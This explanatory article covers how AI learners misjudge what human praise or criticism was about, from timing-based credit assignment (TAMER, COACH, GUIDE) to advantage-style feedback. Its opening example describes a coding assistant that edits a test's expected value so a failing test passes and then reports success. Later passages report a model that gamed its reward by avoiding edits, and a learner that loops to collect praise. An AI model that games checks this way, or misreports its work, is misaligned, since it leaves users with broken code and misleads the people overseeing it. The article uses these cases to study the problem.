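# How AI systems misjudge what human praise or criticism was about

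## What a piece of feedback can be about

Many AI systems learn part of their behaviour from how people react to it. Someone presses a button, gives a rating, picks the better of two answers, pushes a robot's arm aside or types a remark, and a training procedure uses that reaction to change the system. Any reaction used this way is a *feedback signal*. Its *referent* is the thing it was about, such as an action, a message, a property of an answer or a result. People seldom spell out the referent, so the system or whoever built it has to supply one. *Misattribution* means supplying the wrong one.

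Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant, a language model that can read files, change them and run programs, to repair a function that adds sales tax to a price. One test fails because the function drops fractions of a cent instead of rounding them, so it returns $10.82 when the test expects $10.83. The assistant changes the expected figure in the test file to $10.82. Then it tidies a comment, runs the tests again, and reports in a cheerful message that everything passes. The developer writes, "Great, it works now."

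The function is still wrong, but a system that learns from praise will learn something from this praise anyway, and what it learns depends on what it takes the praise to be about.

| What the remark was about | What the learner would do next |
|---|---|
| The last message | End more tasks with a report like this one, whatever work came before it |
| The edit three turns earlier | Make the same change when it next meets a test that is a cent off |
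| The passing result | Aim for passing tests by whatever route is quickest |
| The method | Treat a failing test as something to rewrite, in any program |
| The friendly tone | Write more cheerfully and leave its coding habits alone |
| This project only | Any of the above, but only in this developer's files |

Limiting the praise to one project concerns its *scope*, the range of situations and people the feedback was meant to cover, and can be combined with any of the other readings. The praise was most likely about the result, since a developer who never opened the test file cannot have approved of changing it. Even "the result" needs care, because the developer was pleased to have a working function and doesn't have one.

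Coding agents often edit tests, mostly for good reasons, so an edit to a test is not in itself a bad sign. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 23% of commits (saved sets of changes) by coding agents add or modify test files, compared with 13% of other commits. In the experiment behind *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which is expected when the task calls for new tests. A screen for tampering found no test that an agent had marked to be skipped, and no case where an agent's version passed while the original tests failed. If the developer discovers the changed figure and complains, a learner that attributes the complaint to "touching test files" makes another misattribution and will stop doing much useful work.

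Asking the developer what a remark meant provides more evidence about its referent, but the explanation can also be wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and then justify their choices. In 200 trials, the justification page showed them the answer they had rejected, under a heading that called it their choice. They noticed 9% of the time. Some of those who didn't notice praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. These were quick judgements of unfamiliar text, and developers may well be better at explaining their reactions to their own code.

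### What the learner is adjusting

A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. For the assistant, *s* is the conversation and the files so far, and *a* is its next message or edit. Running the policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of situations and actions: τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). A *feature* is a measurable property of behaviour or of an answer, f(τ), such as the number of test files changed or the length of a reply. Some features are spurious, meaning they accompany approved behaviour in the training data although nobody approved of the features themselves.

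People cannot judge every trajectory, so developers commonly fit a *reward model*, a function that learns from human feedback to score behaviour. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*. When the feedback consists of comparisons, the usual fit makes the chance that people prefer y₁ to y₂ depend only on the gap between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

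*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the procedure of fitting a reward model to human judgements and then training a policy against it. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the average of r(x, y) − β·D, where r(x, y) is the reward model's score, D measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

Lambert explains that standard RLHF gives a whole response one reward, treating all its tokens (the word fragments that a model produces) as a single action. If the assistant's whole session counts as the response, then "Great, it works now" rewards the altered test, the tidied comment and the cheerful report equally. Training can distinguish between them only through other sessions in which they appear separately.

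*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives notation for the missing step. It represents processed feedback as a mapping from a target to a number, T → r, where the target is what this reference calls the referent. The system receives a raw measurement *m*, such as a click or a sentence, and must translate it into both the target and the number, m → (T, r). According to the paper, most machine-learning work treats this translation as trivial. That is reasonable when someone moves a slider next to one particular answer. For free language, one simple translator is a sentiment classifier, which turns a remark into −1, 0 or +1. It would return +1 for the developer's remark without identifying T.

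In the scheme of Metz and colleagues, the target T can be a single action, a stretch of behaviour, a whole episode or the agent's behaviour in general, and it can be either a specific instance or a feature. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes similar distinctions. It also notes that learners can find information about features easier to use, while people may find it harder to judge something abstract than to react to a specific instance. A system that asks which of two answers is better has picked the target itself, but when a user volunteers a remark, the system has to guess which target the user picked.

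### Which moment, and which part of it

*Credit assignment* means dividing praise or blame among the earlier decisions that might have earned it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the problem to a 1961 account by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. A chess program's win or loss is clear, but it doesn't show which of the vast number of internal decisions made during the game were good or bad. Minsky said that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit works when the decisions are independent enough of one another, and that machines of this sort are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

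Minsky gave Friedberg's system as a cautionary example. It tried to write programs of 64 instructions. When a random program did its job, the system credited each instruction separately, at its own position in the list. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky blamed the way the system assigned credit. An instruction is useful only together with its neighbours, so the credit should have gone to groups of instructions that worked together.

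Researchers now distinguish two forms of the problem. *Temporal* credit assignment means working out which moment the feedback was about, such as whether a developer's praise was for the report, the test run, or the edit three turns back. *Structural* credit assignment means working out which component or property it was about, such as the content, method or tone of a single message. Agogino, at NASA's Ames Research Center, showed that the two forms are equivalent. That work dealt with teams of agents, where the structural question is how much each member contributed. But a learner gets different clues for each form, since the timing of a remark helps narrow down the moment it was about but not the property.

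Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, point out that people can often react shortly after the behaviour they are judging. This leaves fewer candidates for what the feedback is about than a reward at the end of a task does. Early systems such as TAMER learned from this kind of quick feedback, which a trainer gave by pressing buttons.

Long coding sessions lose much of that advantage. Cursor, the company behind the Composer coding model, reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that one training attempt can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, with a single reward for the whole attempt. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, gets an error message, and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely changes the final reward. Cursor now adds feedback at the exact point of the error, which in effect specifies what the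 feedback is about.

Minsky's problem also differs from the one that human remarks pose. In chess, a move deserves credit to the extent that it helped cause the win. A remark has causes too, but it also has a meaning. The altered test figure caused the tests to pass, and the passing tests caused the praise. A learner that traced those causes perfectly would give the altered figure full credit, and it would be wrong about what the developer approved of. To avoid this mistake, the learner also needs some idea of what the person saw and wanted.

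### Why a consistent misreading is worse than noise

People make ordinary slips too, and it is reasonable to wonder why misattribution deserves separate treatment. The difference shows up as data accumulate.

Suppose one verdict in five is reversed at random. A method that always deserves approval then scores 0.8 on average, and one that never deserves it scores 0.2. The better method still ranks first, and more verdicts make that ranking more certain. Now suppose that all the verdicts are sincere, but the learner attributes every one to the passing result. If an honest repair gets the tests to pass seven times in ten and rewriting the test does so every time, the learner will measure 0.7 for repairing and 1.0 for rewriting. After ten tries of each, that gap is about two standard errors, which might still be luck. After a thousand tries of each, it is about twenty, and the learner is very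 sure, wrongly, that rewriting the test is better.

A formula from Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, has the same shape. They studied training that combines a few human labels with many labels from another model. When a training step relies on the other model's labels alone, their expression for its expected squared error reduces to

B² + σ²/N

where N is the number of labels, σ² is their random scatter, and B is the consistent bias they introduce. More labels shrink σ²/N towards zero. They leave B² exactly where it was.

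*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends the argument to human annotators. If raters working under the same conditions share a bias on some class of prompts, a reward model is likely to learn it, and training a policy against that model can make the bias more visible. This is a prediction, which experiments with deliberately corrupted labels partly support.

Reward models can tolerate some random errors in their training labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with a quarter of its labels randomised scored 0.804 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models favour the better answer. The score fell to 0.757 with half the labels randomised and to 0.532 with all of them randomised, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Wu found that swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10% of pairs lowered accuracy by less than one percentage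 point.

Which labels are wrong can matter more than how many. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls, the reward signal nearly vanished, but swapping the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. Both errors were systematic and only one did great harm, so the result does not show that systematic errors are always worse than random ones. Neither experiment tested misattribution, because the researchers reversed the verdicts without changing what the feedback was about.

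*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a closer case from practice. The team trained Composer on its users' reactions and used large batches to deal with the noise in that signal. Large batches did not fix a flaw in how they computed the reward. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, so it could not be penalized for code it never wrote. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and its editing rate would have fallen steeply if the engineers had not noticed and changed the reward. The error was in the formula, not in anyone's reading of a remark, but both kinds of error affect the policy in the same way, by consistently rewarding the wrong behavior and so making it more frequent.

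Some consistent errors are harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested a systematic shift in the ratings, and performance barely changed. A rater who scores everything one point too high still ranks the answers correctly. An error does damage when it varies with the behaviour being rated, as in misattribution, where one way of working gets the credit that another earned.

To work out what feedback was about, a system that learns from people has to make several decisions. It has to decide which moment the trainer was judging and what the trainer was comparing the behaviour with. In a conversation, it has to find the part that a reaction refers to. It also has to turn a remark or a physical correction into rewards on features, separate approval of a result from approval of the method, work out which property of an answer people preferred, and decide how widely to apply the feedback. Someone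 then has to test the learned reward and correct any credit the system assigned wrongly.

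## Matching delayed feedback to the moment it judged

Feedback on live behaviour arrives late. A person watching a robot has to see what it did, judge it and press a button, and the robot carries on acting in the meantime. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual lag at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so it made somewhere between 6 and 24 more choices before a press arrived. (In a conversation a reaction may refer back several messages, which reaction time can't explain.)

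The delay in human feedback hardly matters when an agent acts slowly. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) reports from experience that trainers can label individual actions that are several seconds apart, but not when several actions happen every second. Knox and Stone did not look for the exact threshold, but they built a method for the faster case, and much of the later work starts from it.

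### How TAMER learns from a button

Knox and Stone named their system TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. It divides time into *steps*, each lasting from one choice of action to the next, and it repeats the same cycle throughout training:

1. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and may press one key to approve or another to disapprove. TAMER records the press as a positive or negative number, *h*.
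2. A *credit assigner* divides the press among the recent steps that it might have been about.
3. A supervised learner, meaning a program that learns to predict labels from labelled examples, compares *h* with the reward it expected from the trainer. It then corrects Ĥ(s, a), its prediction of the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*.
4. The agent takes whichever available action has the highest prediction.

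A good move may bring reward only much later, so most reinforcement learning plans for future reward. TAMER doesn't, because Knox and Stone reasoned that attentive trainers have already considered the long-term effects before they press the feedback button. Each press would then be a complete judgment of something that happened moments ago.

TAMER also doesn't learn from silence. If the trainer presses nothing, it skips the update, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied and finished. Its predictions can be too large or too small without doing harm, as long as they rank the actions in each situation as the trainer would.

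### Dividing a press among the steps before it

The credit assigner needs a *delay density*, f(x), which describes how likely a trainer is to react x seconds after the behaviour. Knox and Stone set it to zero below 0.2 seconds, because reaction-time experiments suggest that people can't respond faster than that. If a press arrives at time T, the credit for a step that ran from t_start to t_end is the probability that the behaviour the trainer had in mind happened during that step:

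c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = T − t_end to x = T − t_start

The credits add up to 1 because the method assumes every press is about exactly one step. Knox and Stone conceded that this would sometimes be false, but they expected little harm from it, since several recent steps share the credit.

Suppose a trainer wants a robot to stop in front of a doorway. The trainer's feedback delay is uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, so its density f(x) is 1/0.6 in that range and zero outside it. The robot acts in steps of 0.15 seconds. It brakes at the doorway, stands still for a moment and begins to turn left. Just as a step ends, the trainer presses the approval button once.

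| Time before the press | What the robot was doing | Overlap with the 0.2–0.8 s range | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 s | Turning left | None | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 s | Turning left | 0.10 s | 0.167 |
| 0.30–0.45 s | Standing still | 0.15 s | 0.25 |
| 0.45–0.60 s | Braking | 0.15 s | 0.25 |
| 0.60–0.75 s | Rolling forward | 0.15 s | 0.25 |
| 0.75–0.90 s | Rolling forward | 0.05 s | 0.083 |

A learner that credits the current step is always wrong here. It would learn to associate left turns with praise, and if the robot tends to turn left after stopping, every repetition would strengthen the mistake. Crediting the previous step would be right one time in six, and no rule that picks a single step can be right more than one time in four.

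The density doesn't single out the braking either. Braking gets a quarter of the credit, the same as the standing still that followed it, so later presses have to separate the two. If the robot sometimes brakes and then turns right, or brakes after reversing, braking keeps getting credit while the actions around it change, and its predicted feedback rises above theirs. But if a left turn always follows the braking, the turn gets a share of the approval every time. TAMER doesn't learn from silence, so the trainer has to notice the turn and disapprove of it to take that share away.

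### Different uses for the same credits

Once it has the credits, a learner still has to decide what to do with them. Poole and Lee describe two options. Knox and Stone's 2009 version weights the predictions within each label. It treats the press as one label and compares it with a blend of the predictions for all the steps that share the credit:

error = h − Σᵢ cᵢ · Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The other option sums weighted labels for each step. Every step gets its own label, made up of its share of each press that came after it:

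errorᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ · hⱼ − Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here cᵢⱼ is the credit that step *i* receives from press *j*.

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, used the credits in yet another way. Their learner pushes the prediction for every step in the window towards the full value of the press, and the credit controls how much each error counts:

loss = Σᵢ cᵢ · (Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − h)²

These formulas look alike but can lead to quite different predictions. Take the doorway press again, with a value of +1. Suppose all predictions start at zero, the learner can adjust each step's prediction separately, and it trains on this one press until no error remains.

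| Use of the credits | Final prediction for the braking (credit 0.25) | Final prediction for the earliest step (credit 0.083) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight the predictions | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| Sum the weighted labels | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Weight the errors | 1 | 1 |

Summing labels splits each press into fractions, which add up when presses come quickly. Four rapid presses about the same movement produce a label roughly four times as large as one press would, so the trainer's pressing speed affects the label whether or not the trainer means it to.

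Weighting the errors has a different weakness. If the learner trained on this press alone, it would end up giving the partial left turn the same full approval as the braking. Over many presses, each prediction settles near the credit-weighted average of the presses that covered it. If all of those presses were approving, the average is +1 for everything in the window, so the learner also needs disapproving presses to tell the action that caused the approval from the actions around it.

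### COACH's fixed delay and fading record

MacGlashan and colleagues took a simpler approach to timing in Real-time COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). COACH changes the policy directly, without learning a model of the trainer's rewards. It treats a press as a judgement of an action relative to the robot's current behaviour, which is separate from the question of when the action happened.

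For the timing, COACH assumes a constant delay of *d* steps. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running record of the adjustments that would make recent actions more likely. At every step it does the following:

e ← λ · e + g

θ ← θ + α · f · e

In the first line, *g* is the adjustment that favours the action taken *d* steps ago, and λ is a number slightly below 1 that makes older entries fade. In the second line, θ is the policy's settings, α is the learning rate and *f* is the trainer's feedback. If nobody presses anything, *f* is zero and the policy doesn't change.

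On their robot, MacGlashan and colleagues set *d* to 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds, the short end of the range they gave for human reactions. The trace accounts for longer delays. With λ = 0.95, an entry loses half its weight about every 0.45 seconds, and about 60% of the total weight falls on actions between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds old. This works much like a delay density that starts at 0.2 seconds and tails off.

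The robot had a second trace with λ = 0.9999, which takes nearly four minutes to lose half its weight. The trainer's ordinary +1 and −1 buttons used the short trace, and a special +4 button used the long one. An action from two minutes earlier kept about 70% of its weight in the long trace, so a +4 press rewarded more or less everything the robot had done recently. The trainer could therefore indicate whether feedback was about a moment or a whole sequence, and the learner didn't have to infer it.

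The long trace was useful for luring, a technique borrowed from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then pressed +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. MacGlashan and colleagues taught it five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. TAMER, using summed labels and delays distributed uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, learned three of the five. It failed on the lure task, as the researchers had expected, because it cannot reinforce a long history.

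This was a demonstration, not a controlled comparison, and the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew what each button did. MacGlashan and colleagues also attribute some of TAMER's trouble to how it interprets feedback rather than to timing.

### What the experiments say about delay

The original TAMER experiments show that the whole system worked, but reveal little about its credit assigner. In Tetris, agents made less than one move per second, so Knox and Stone used no delay density. After two practice runs, nine people trained agents that cleared an average of 65.89 lines by the third game. Knox and Stone also tried Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learned from the game's score, and it reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but learned nothing in the first several hundred games. Most of the trainers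 had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

Mountain Car is the faster test, with an action about every 0.15 seconds. A simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to reach the top. Knox and Stone assumed that feedback delays were uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. A press at the end of a step therefore gives that step no credit and gives the three steps before it 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, going back in time. With 19 trainers, TAMER agents on average beat a version of Sarsa tuned for quick learning. They also beat a version tuned for longer training for the first five episodes, after which the two did about equally well. Nobody trained a car without the credit assigner, so its contribution is unknown.

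Deep TAMER applied the method to the Atari game Bowling, where the learner sees only pixels. Warnell and colleagues first trained a neural network to compress the screen images, then trained a second network to predict the human's feedback from the compressed version. They assumed that feedback came anywhere from 0.2 to 4 seconds after the behavior it judged. At about 20 steps per second, each piece of feedback was therefore spread over about 76 steps, with about 1.3% of the credit going to each. Trainers gave feedback roughly once every 25 steps, so a typical step received credit from three pieces of feedback. The system stored every pairing of a step with feedback and trained on them repeatedly.

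The method worked even with credit spread so thinly. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. After 7 minutes, the agents' average score passed the trainers' own average, and six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that outplayed them. Two leading reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same time. The original TAMER also failed, probably because its linear model couldn't extract useful information from pixels.

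A wide window includes the right moment even when the designer has little idea of the true delay. Poole and Lee report that the wide uniform density worked well in Deep TAMER, while a gamma density, with a peak and a long tail, did far worse. With the settings they give, the gamma density has an average delay of 0.56 seconds and assigns nearly all the credit to the two seconds before the feedback. Later researchers estimated the delay in a version of Bowling at about two seconds. If that holds for the Atari game too, the gamma density gave most of the credit to what happened after the behaviour the trainer was judging. More feedback would not have removed this error, because it would have been consistent.

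In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested more directly what happens when a learner ignores delay. Their simulated observers approved of every move that brought an agent closer to the goal of a small maze and disapproved of every other move. The feedback arrived 0, 1 or 2 steps late, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

One learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. It learned only from rewards built into the maze. A second learner added the observer's feedback to those rewards at the moment it arrived, which gave it a clear advantage over the plain DQN when there was no delay. When the feedback was delayed, the second learner attached 70% of it to the wrong move and lost its advantage. For example, if an agent steps towards the goal and then away from it, a one-step delay attaches the approval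 for the first step to the second.

Arakawa and colleagues also write that ignoring delay can make the effects of human feedback "totally 'negative'". Their maze results are milder. The second learner fell to about the level of the plain network, not clearly below it, so the feedback had become useless and the time people spent giving it was wasted.

Their own system, DQN-TAMER, learns to predict the maze's rewards and the observer's feedback separately. It chooses actions by adding the two predictions, and gradually reduces the weight on the predicted feedback. It outperformed the other learners even though it wrongly assumed that delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps were equally likely.

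That is encouraging, but the assumed delay was close to the true one. It averaged 1 step and the true delay 0.8, and both ranged from 0 to 2. DQN-TAMER also kept the two sources of reward apart, which the learner that ignored delay did not, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the delay model. Arakawa and colleagues also trained a real robot car from a person's facial expressions. It learned its maze even though the software misread about 15% of the expressions, but they did not compare versions of the car with and without delay handling.

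### One delay for everyone

More recent systems for real-time feedback mostly use simpler delay models. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had 50 people with no special training rate agents in three games. Each person gave a continuous rating by moving a mouse pointer over a scale. GUIDE assumes one constant delay per game and shifts the whole stream of ratings back by that amount. The delay was 2 seconds for a version of Bowling, and 1 second for a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek, both set in mazes. Zhang and colleagues chose these values after preliminary trials on themselves.

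A constant shift makes more sense for a continuous rating than for a single press. If the rating changes slowly, a shift that is half a second off still attaches roughly the right value to most moments. The values will be least accurate when the agent's behaviour changes suddenly.

With ten minutes of feedback, agents in the maze games succeeded up to 30 percentage points more often than the same algorithm without human feedback. Averaged over all 50 trainers, they also beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 points. In Bowling, the methods performed about equally well.

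GUIDE learned from the games' own rewards as well as from people, while the updated Deep TAMER learned only from people, so the 40-point difference isn't good evidence that constant delays work better. Deep TAMER's delay window may also have hurt its results. In the maze games, it spread credit over the period from 0.2 to 1 second before each piece of feedback. If people take about a second to react in those games, as GUIDE's setting implies, the window should have been centred on 1 second instead of ending there.

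Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused the ratings from GUIDE and kept its pairing of ratings with behaviour. Because a trainer's standards may drift over a session, they converted the ratings into comparisons between moments within the same five-second window, which contains ten moments. An error in the assumed delay could do more damage to these comparisons than to the original ratings. If a trainer reacts a second later than GUIDE assumes, every rating is two moments away from the behaviour it judged, and a comparison between neighbouring moments can easily come out backwards. Even so, when Ji and Chen pooled the reward models from all the trainers, the resulting agents did better in the harder games than agents trained on expert-written rewards. The assumed delay must have been close enough to preserve much of what the trainers meant.

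People differ in how fast they react, but these systems don't account for this. In the largest of these studies, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), 561 science museum visitors aged 6 to 72 trained TAMER agents to play a version of Super Mario. The credit assigner described in the paper uses the same delay density for every trainer.

In GUIDE, trainers who did better on a reflex test tended to produce better hide-and-seek agents. Zhang and colleagues think the likely reason is that quicker trainers' feedback was matched more closely to the actions it judged. They had every trainer's reflex score but didn't use it to set that trainer's delay. The score alone would not have been enough, because the test measured how fast people clicked when a screen changed colour, and judging a move in a game takes longer. A short calibration, in which the trainer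 rates moves that are obviously good or bad, might give a better estimate of the delay.

### Timing as evidence of what the person wanted

The timing of a correction can be a source of information as well as error, because people choose when to step in. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, investigated whether a robot could use that timing to infer the person's goal.

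The data came from an earlier experiment in which 120 people supervised a robot arm as it placed shaped blocks into colour-coded holes. Participants could take hold of the gripper and move it whenever they liked, and they did so 3,585 times in 7,435 trials. The experimenters told participants that the robot was learning from them, but it was following planned paths, some of which led slightly off target or to a hole of the wrong colour.

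Wang and colleagues first trained a model to predict when a person would step in, given the robot's path and the correct hole. They then used Bayes' rule to turn this around:

P(goal | time of correction, path) ∝ P(time of correction | goal, path)

If the arm is heading for the blue hole, someone who wants the block in a red hole across the board has reason to intervene early, while someone who wants it in the blue hole has no reason to intervene until the arm starts to miss. A late grab is therefore evidence that the person wants the blue hole. The model averaged its predictions over 1.2 seconds around the actual grab, so they did not have to be accurate to a split second.

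The prediction model worked best when it used several features of the motion, such as whether the arm was heading straight for the goal and how steadily it was moving. A model that used only the efficiency of the path did worse. Removing the distance to the goal improved most of the predictions. Wang and colleagues conclude that people respond to the path so far, not just to where the arm is when they grab it. If they are right, these corrections are about a stretch of movement, and TAMER's assumption that each reaction is about a single step doesn't suit them.

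The main test compared three ways of inferring the goal at the start of a correction. One used the correction's timing, another used where the person grabbed the gripper and which way they began to push, and the third used both. For corrections that began within the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the robot's path, the combination came closer to the true goal than either source alone. When Wang and colleagues included corrections from the last 10% of the path, the combination did worse than position and direction alone.

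Many participants had waited until the very end to step in. By then the gripper was usually close to the right hole, so its position already showed which hole was right and the timing added little information. The timing of late corrections is also harder to interpret because the person had little of the path left in which to act differently.

Timing didn't help at the end of a correction either. People generally let go of the gripper very near the hole they wanted, and adding the correction's start time to a model that already had the release point did not improve it. Wang and colleagues think timing might still help at that stage in more complicated tasks, where the release point is less informative. They haven't yet tested timing on a robot that responds during the correction, when their results suggest it would be most useful.

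## Deciding what the trainer was comparing the behaviour with

Suppose a dog usually tramples a flowerbed on its way to the house, but today it takes a long route around the bed and its owner says "good". Even a learner that knows which moment the owner was praising has to decide what standard the owner was applying.

| Reading of "good" | What the learner does |
|---|---|
| A quantity to collect, like a biscuit | Looks for whatever brings the most praise over time |
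| A verdict that the action was right | Takes the long route every time |
| A remark that the action beat the dog's usual behaviour | Takes the long route more often for now, and expects the praise to stop once that is normal |

Researchers call these *reward*, *policy feedback* and *advantage feedback*. *Advantage* is how much better or worse an action is than what a given policy would achieve from the same situation.

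People seem to know that a lesson can fail if the learner misreads it. Mott and Solomon (2025) asked laypeople about punishments aimed either at an action or at the person who did it. The laypeople's predictions of the recipient's later behaviour depended on what the recipient believed the punishment was about, even when that belief was wrong.

### The same step, praised or scolded

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback depends on what the learner did before. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares. An "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. The researchers told participants which kind of dog they had and showed them examples of each.

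Training lasted three episodes, and participants rated every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). Each dog behaved according to its type in the first two episodes. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, so all participants judged the same first step.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the first step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
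| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

A learner that treats praise as a fixed verdict on the step can't explain these numbers, because the step was equally correct for every dog and only the dogs' records differed.

The results don't fit advantage exactly either. An "alright" dog that keeps behaving the same way is doing no better or worse than its own policy, so its feedback should be about zero, but participants clearly disapproved. Perhaps they thought two rounds of training should have had some effect. Feedback in the "alright" and "good" groups also didn't differ reliably. The experiment is good evidence that people take past behaviour into account, but weaker evidence for any particular formula.

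### Why advantage changes sign

Write Q(s, a) for the total future reward a learner can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its policy. V(s) is the average of those values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The dog can take three routes to the house. Trampling the flowerbed is worth 2, the long way round is worth 6 and the short path is worth 10. We assume the dog already behaves well everywhere else, so these values stay fixed while its habits change.

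| Stage of training | How often it tramples / goes round / takes the path | V | Advantage of trampling | Advantage of going round | Advantage of the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% / 5% / 5% | 2.6 | −0.6 | +3.4 | +7.4 |
| Middle | 10% / 80% / 10% | 6.0 | −4.0 | 0 | +4.0 |
| Late | 5% / 5% / 90% | 9.4 | −7.4 | −3.4 | +0.6 |

The detour is worth 6 throughout. Its advantage turns negative when the dog's average rises above 6, so a trainer who gives this kind of feedback will praise the dog for taking the detour early on and scold it for doing so later. Praise for the short path shrinks from 7.4 to 0.6 and would reach zero if the dog always took that path.

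MacGlashan and colleagues point out that advantage reproduces three strategies based on established ways of training animals: reducing praise as a good habit forms, reacting more strongly to bigger improvements, and rewarding a half-right action until the learner can do better.

A learner that treats these numbers as fixed scores can end up with the wrong ranking. If it mostly took the detour early in training and the path later, it would score the detour at about 3.4 and the path at about 0.6. It would then go back to the detour, even though all the feedback was accurate when the trainer gave it.

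Ratings of a chatbot could cause the same error in a reward model. If users become harder to please as the chatbot improves, a mediocre answer from an early version may get a higher rating than a good answer from a later one. Asking people to compare two answers side by side reduces this risk, and Ji and Chen turned drifting ratings into comparisons for the same reason.

### How COACH uses the comparison

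MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH for this kind of feedback. Leaving aside its handling of delay, its update is:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

As before, θ is the policy's settings, α is the learning rate and *f* is the feedback. Changing the settings in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a), the action's current probability, stops the policy from favouring an action just because it comes up often.

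Many standard algorithms make the same update as COACH, but have to learn a separate estimate of each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse than expected the action turned out. COACH uses the trainer's feedback in place of that estimate. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

Suppose the dog keeps a numerical preference for each route and chooses a route with probability proportional to e raised to that preference. The formula changes the preference for the chosen route by α · f · (1 − π). With α = 0.1, early praise for going round raises that preference by 0.1 × 3.4 × 0.95, or about 0.32. Late criticism lowers it by the same amount. Late praise for the short path raises the preference for that path by only 0.006, and silence changes nothing, so a trainer can gradually stop praising the dog without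 weakening the habit.

TAMER learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction. It can stop doing something it has learned when the trainer praises it less. MacGlashan and colleagues designed a task to show this on their robot, which was meant to stay still whenever it could see a pink ball and move forward if it saw only a cylinder.

1. They showed it the ball alone and rewarded it for staying with many rapid presses, which added up to a large reward.
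2. They showed it the cylinder alone and trained it to move forward.
3. They showed it both objects, and it correctly stayed still.
4. They rewarded it for staying with a single press, and it moved forward.

The single press lowered TAMER's estimate of what staying was worth. If TAMER had predicted 4 for staying and 2 for moving forward, a press worth 1 would pull the first prediction down, and the robot would move once that prediction fell below 2. The trainer would have done better to give no feedback, at least with a version of TAMER that ignores steps without feedback. COACH doesn't have this problem, because any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

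### Learners that go round in circles for praise

A learner that treats praise as a quantity to collect fails in a different way. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, describe a dog called Fido, whose owner gives him a biscuit for every step along the path towards the house. If Fido wants as many biscuits as possible, he will walk back and forth along the path and never go in. This is a *positive reward cycle*, a loop that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain.

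The learner's incentive to follow the loop depends on the *discount factor*, γ, a number from 0 to 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, so a learner with γ = 0 counts only the next reward, while one with γ near 1 also gives weight to rewards far in the future.

Put Fido one step from the door. Going in earns one biscuit and ends the session. Stepping back earns a scolding worth −0.5, and stepping forward again earns another biscuit. Pacing like this forever is worth:

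−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

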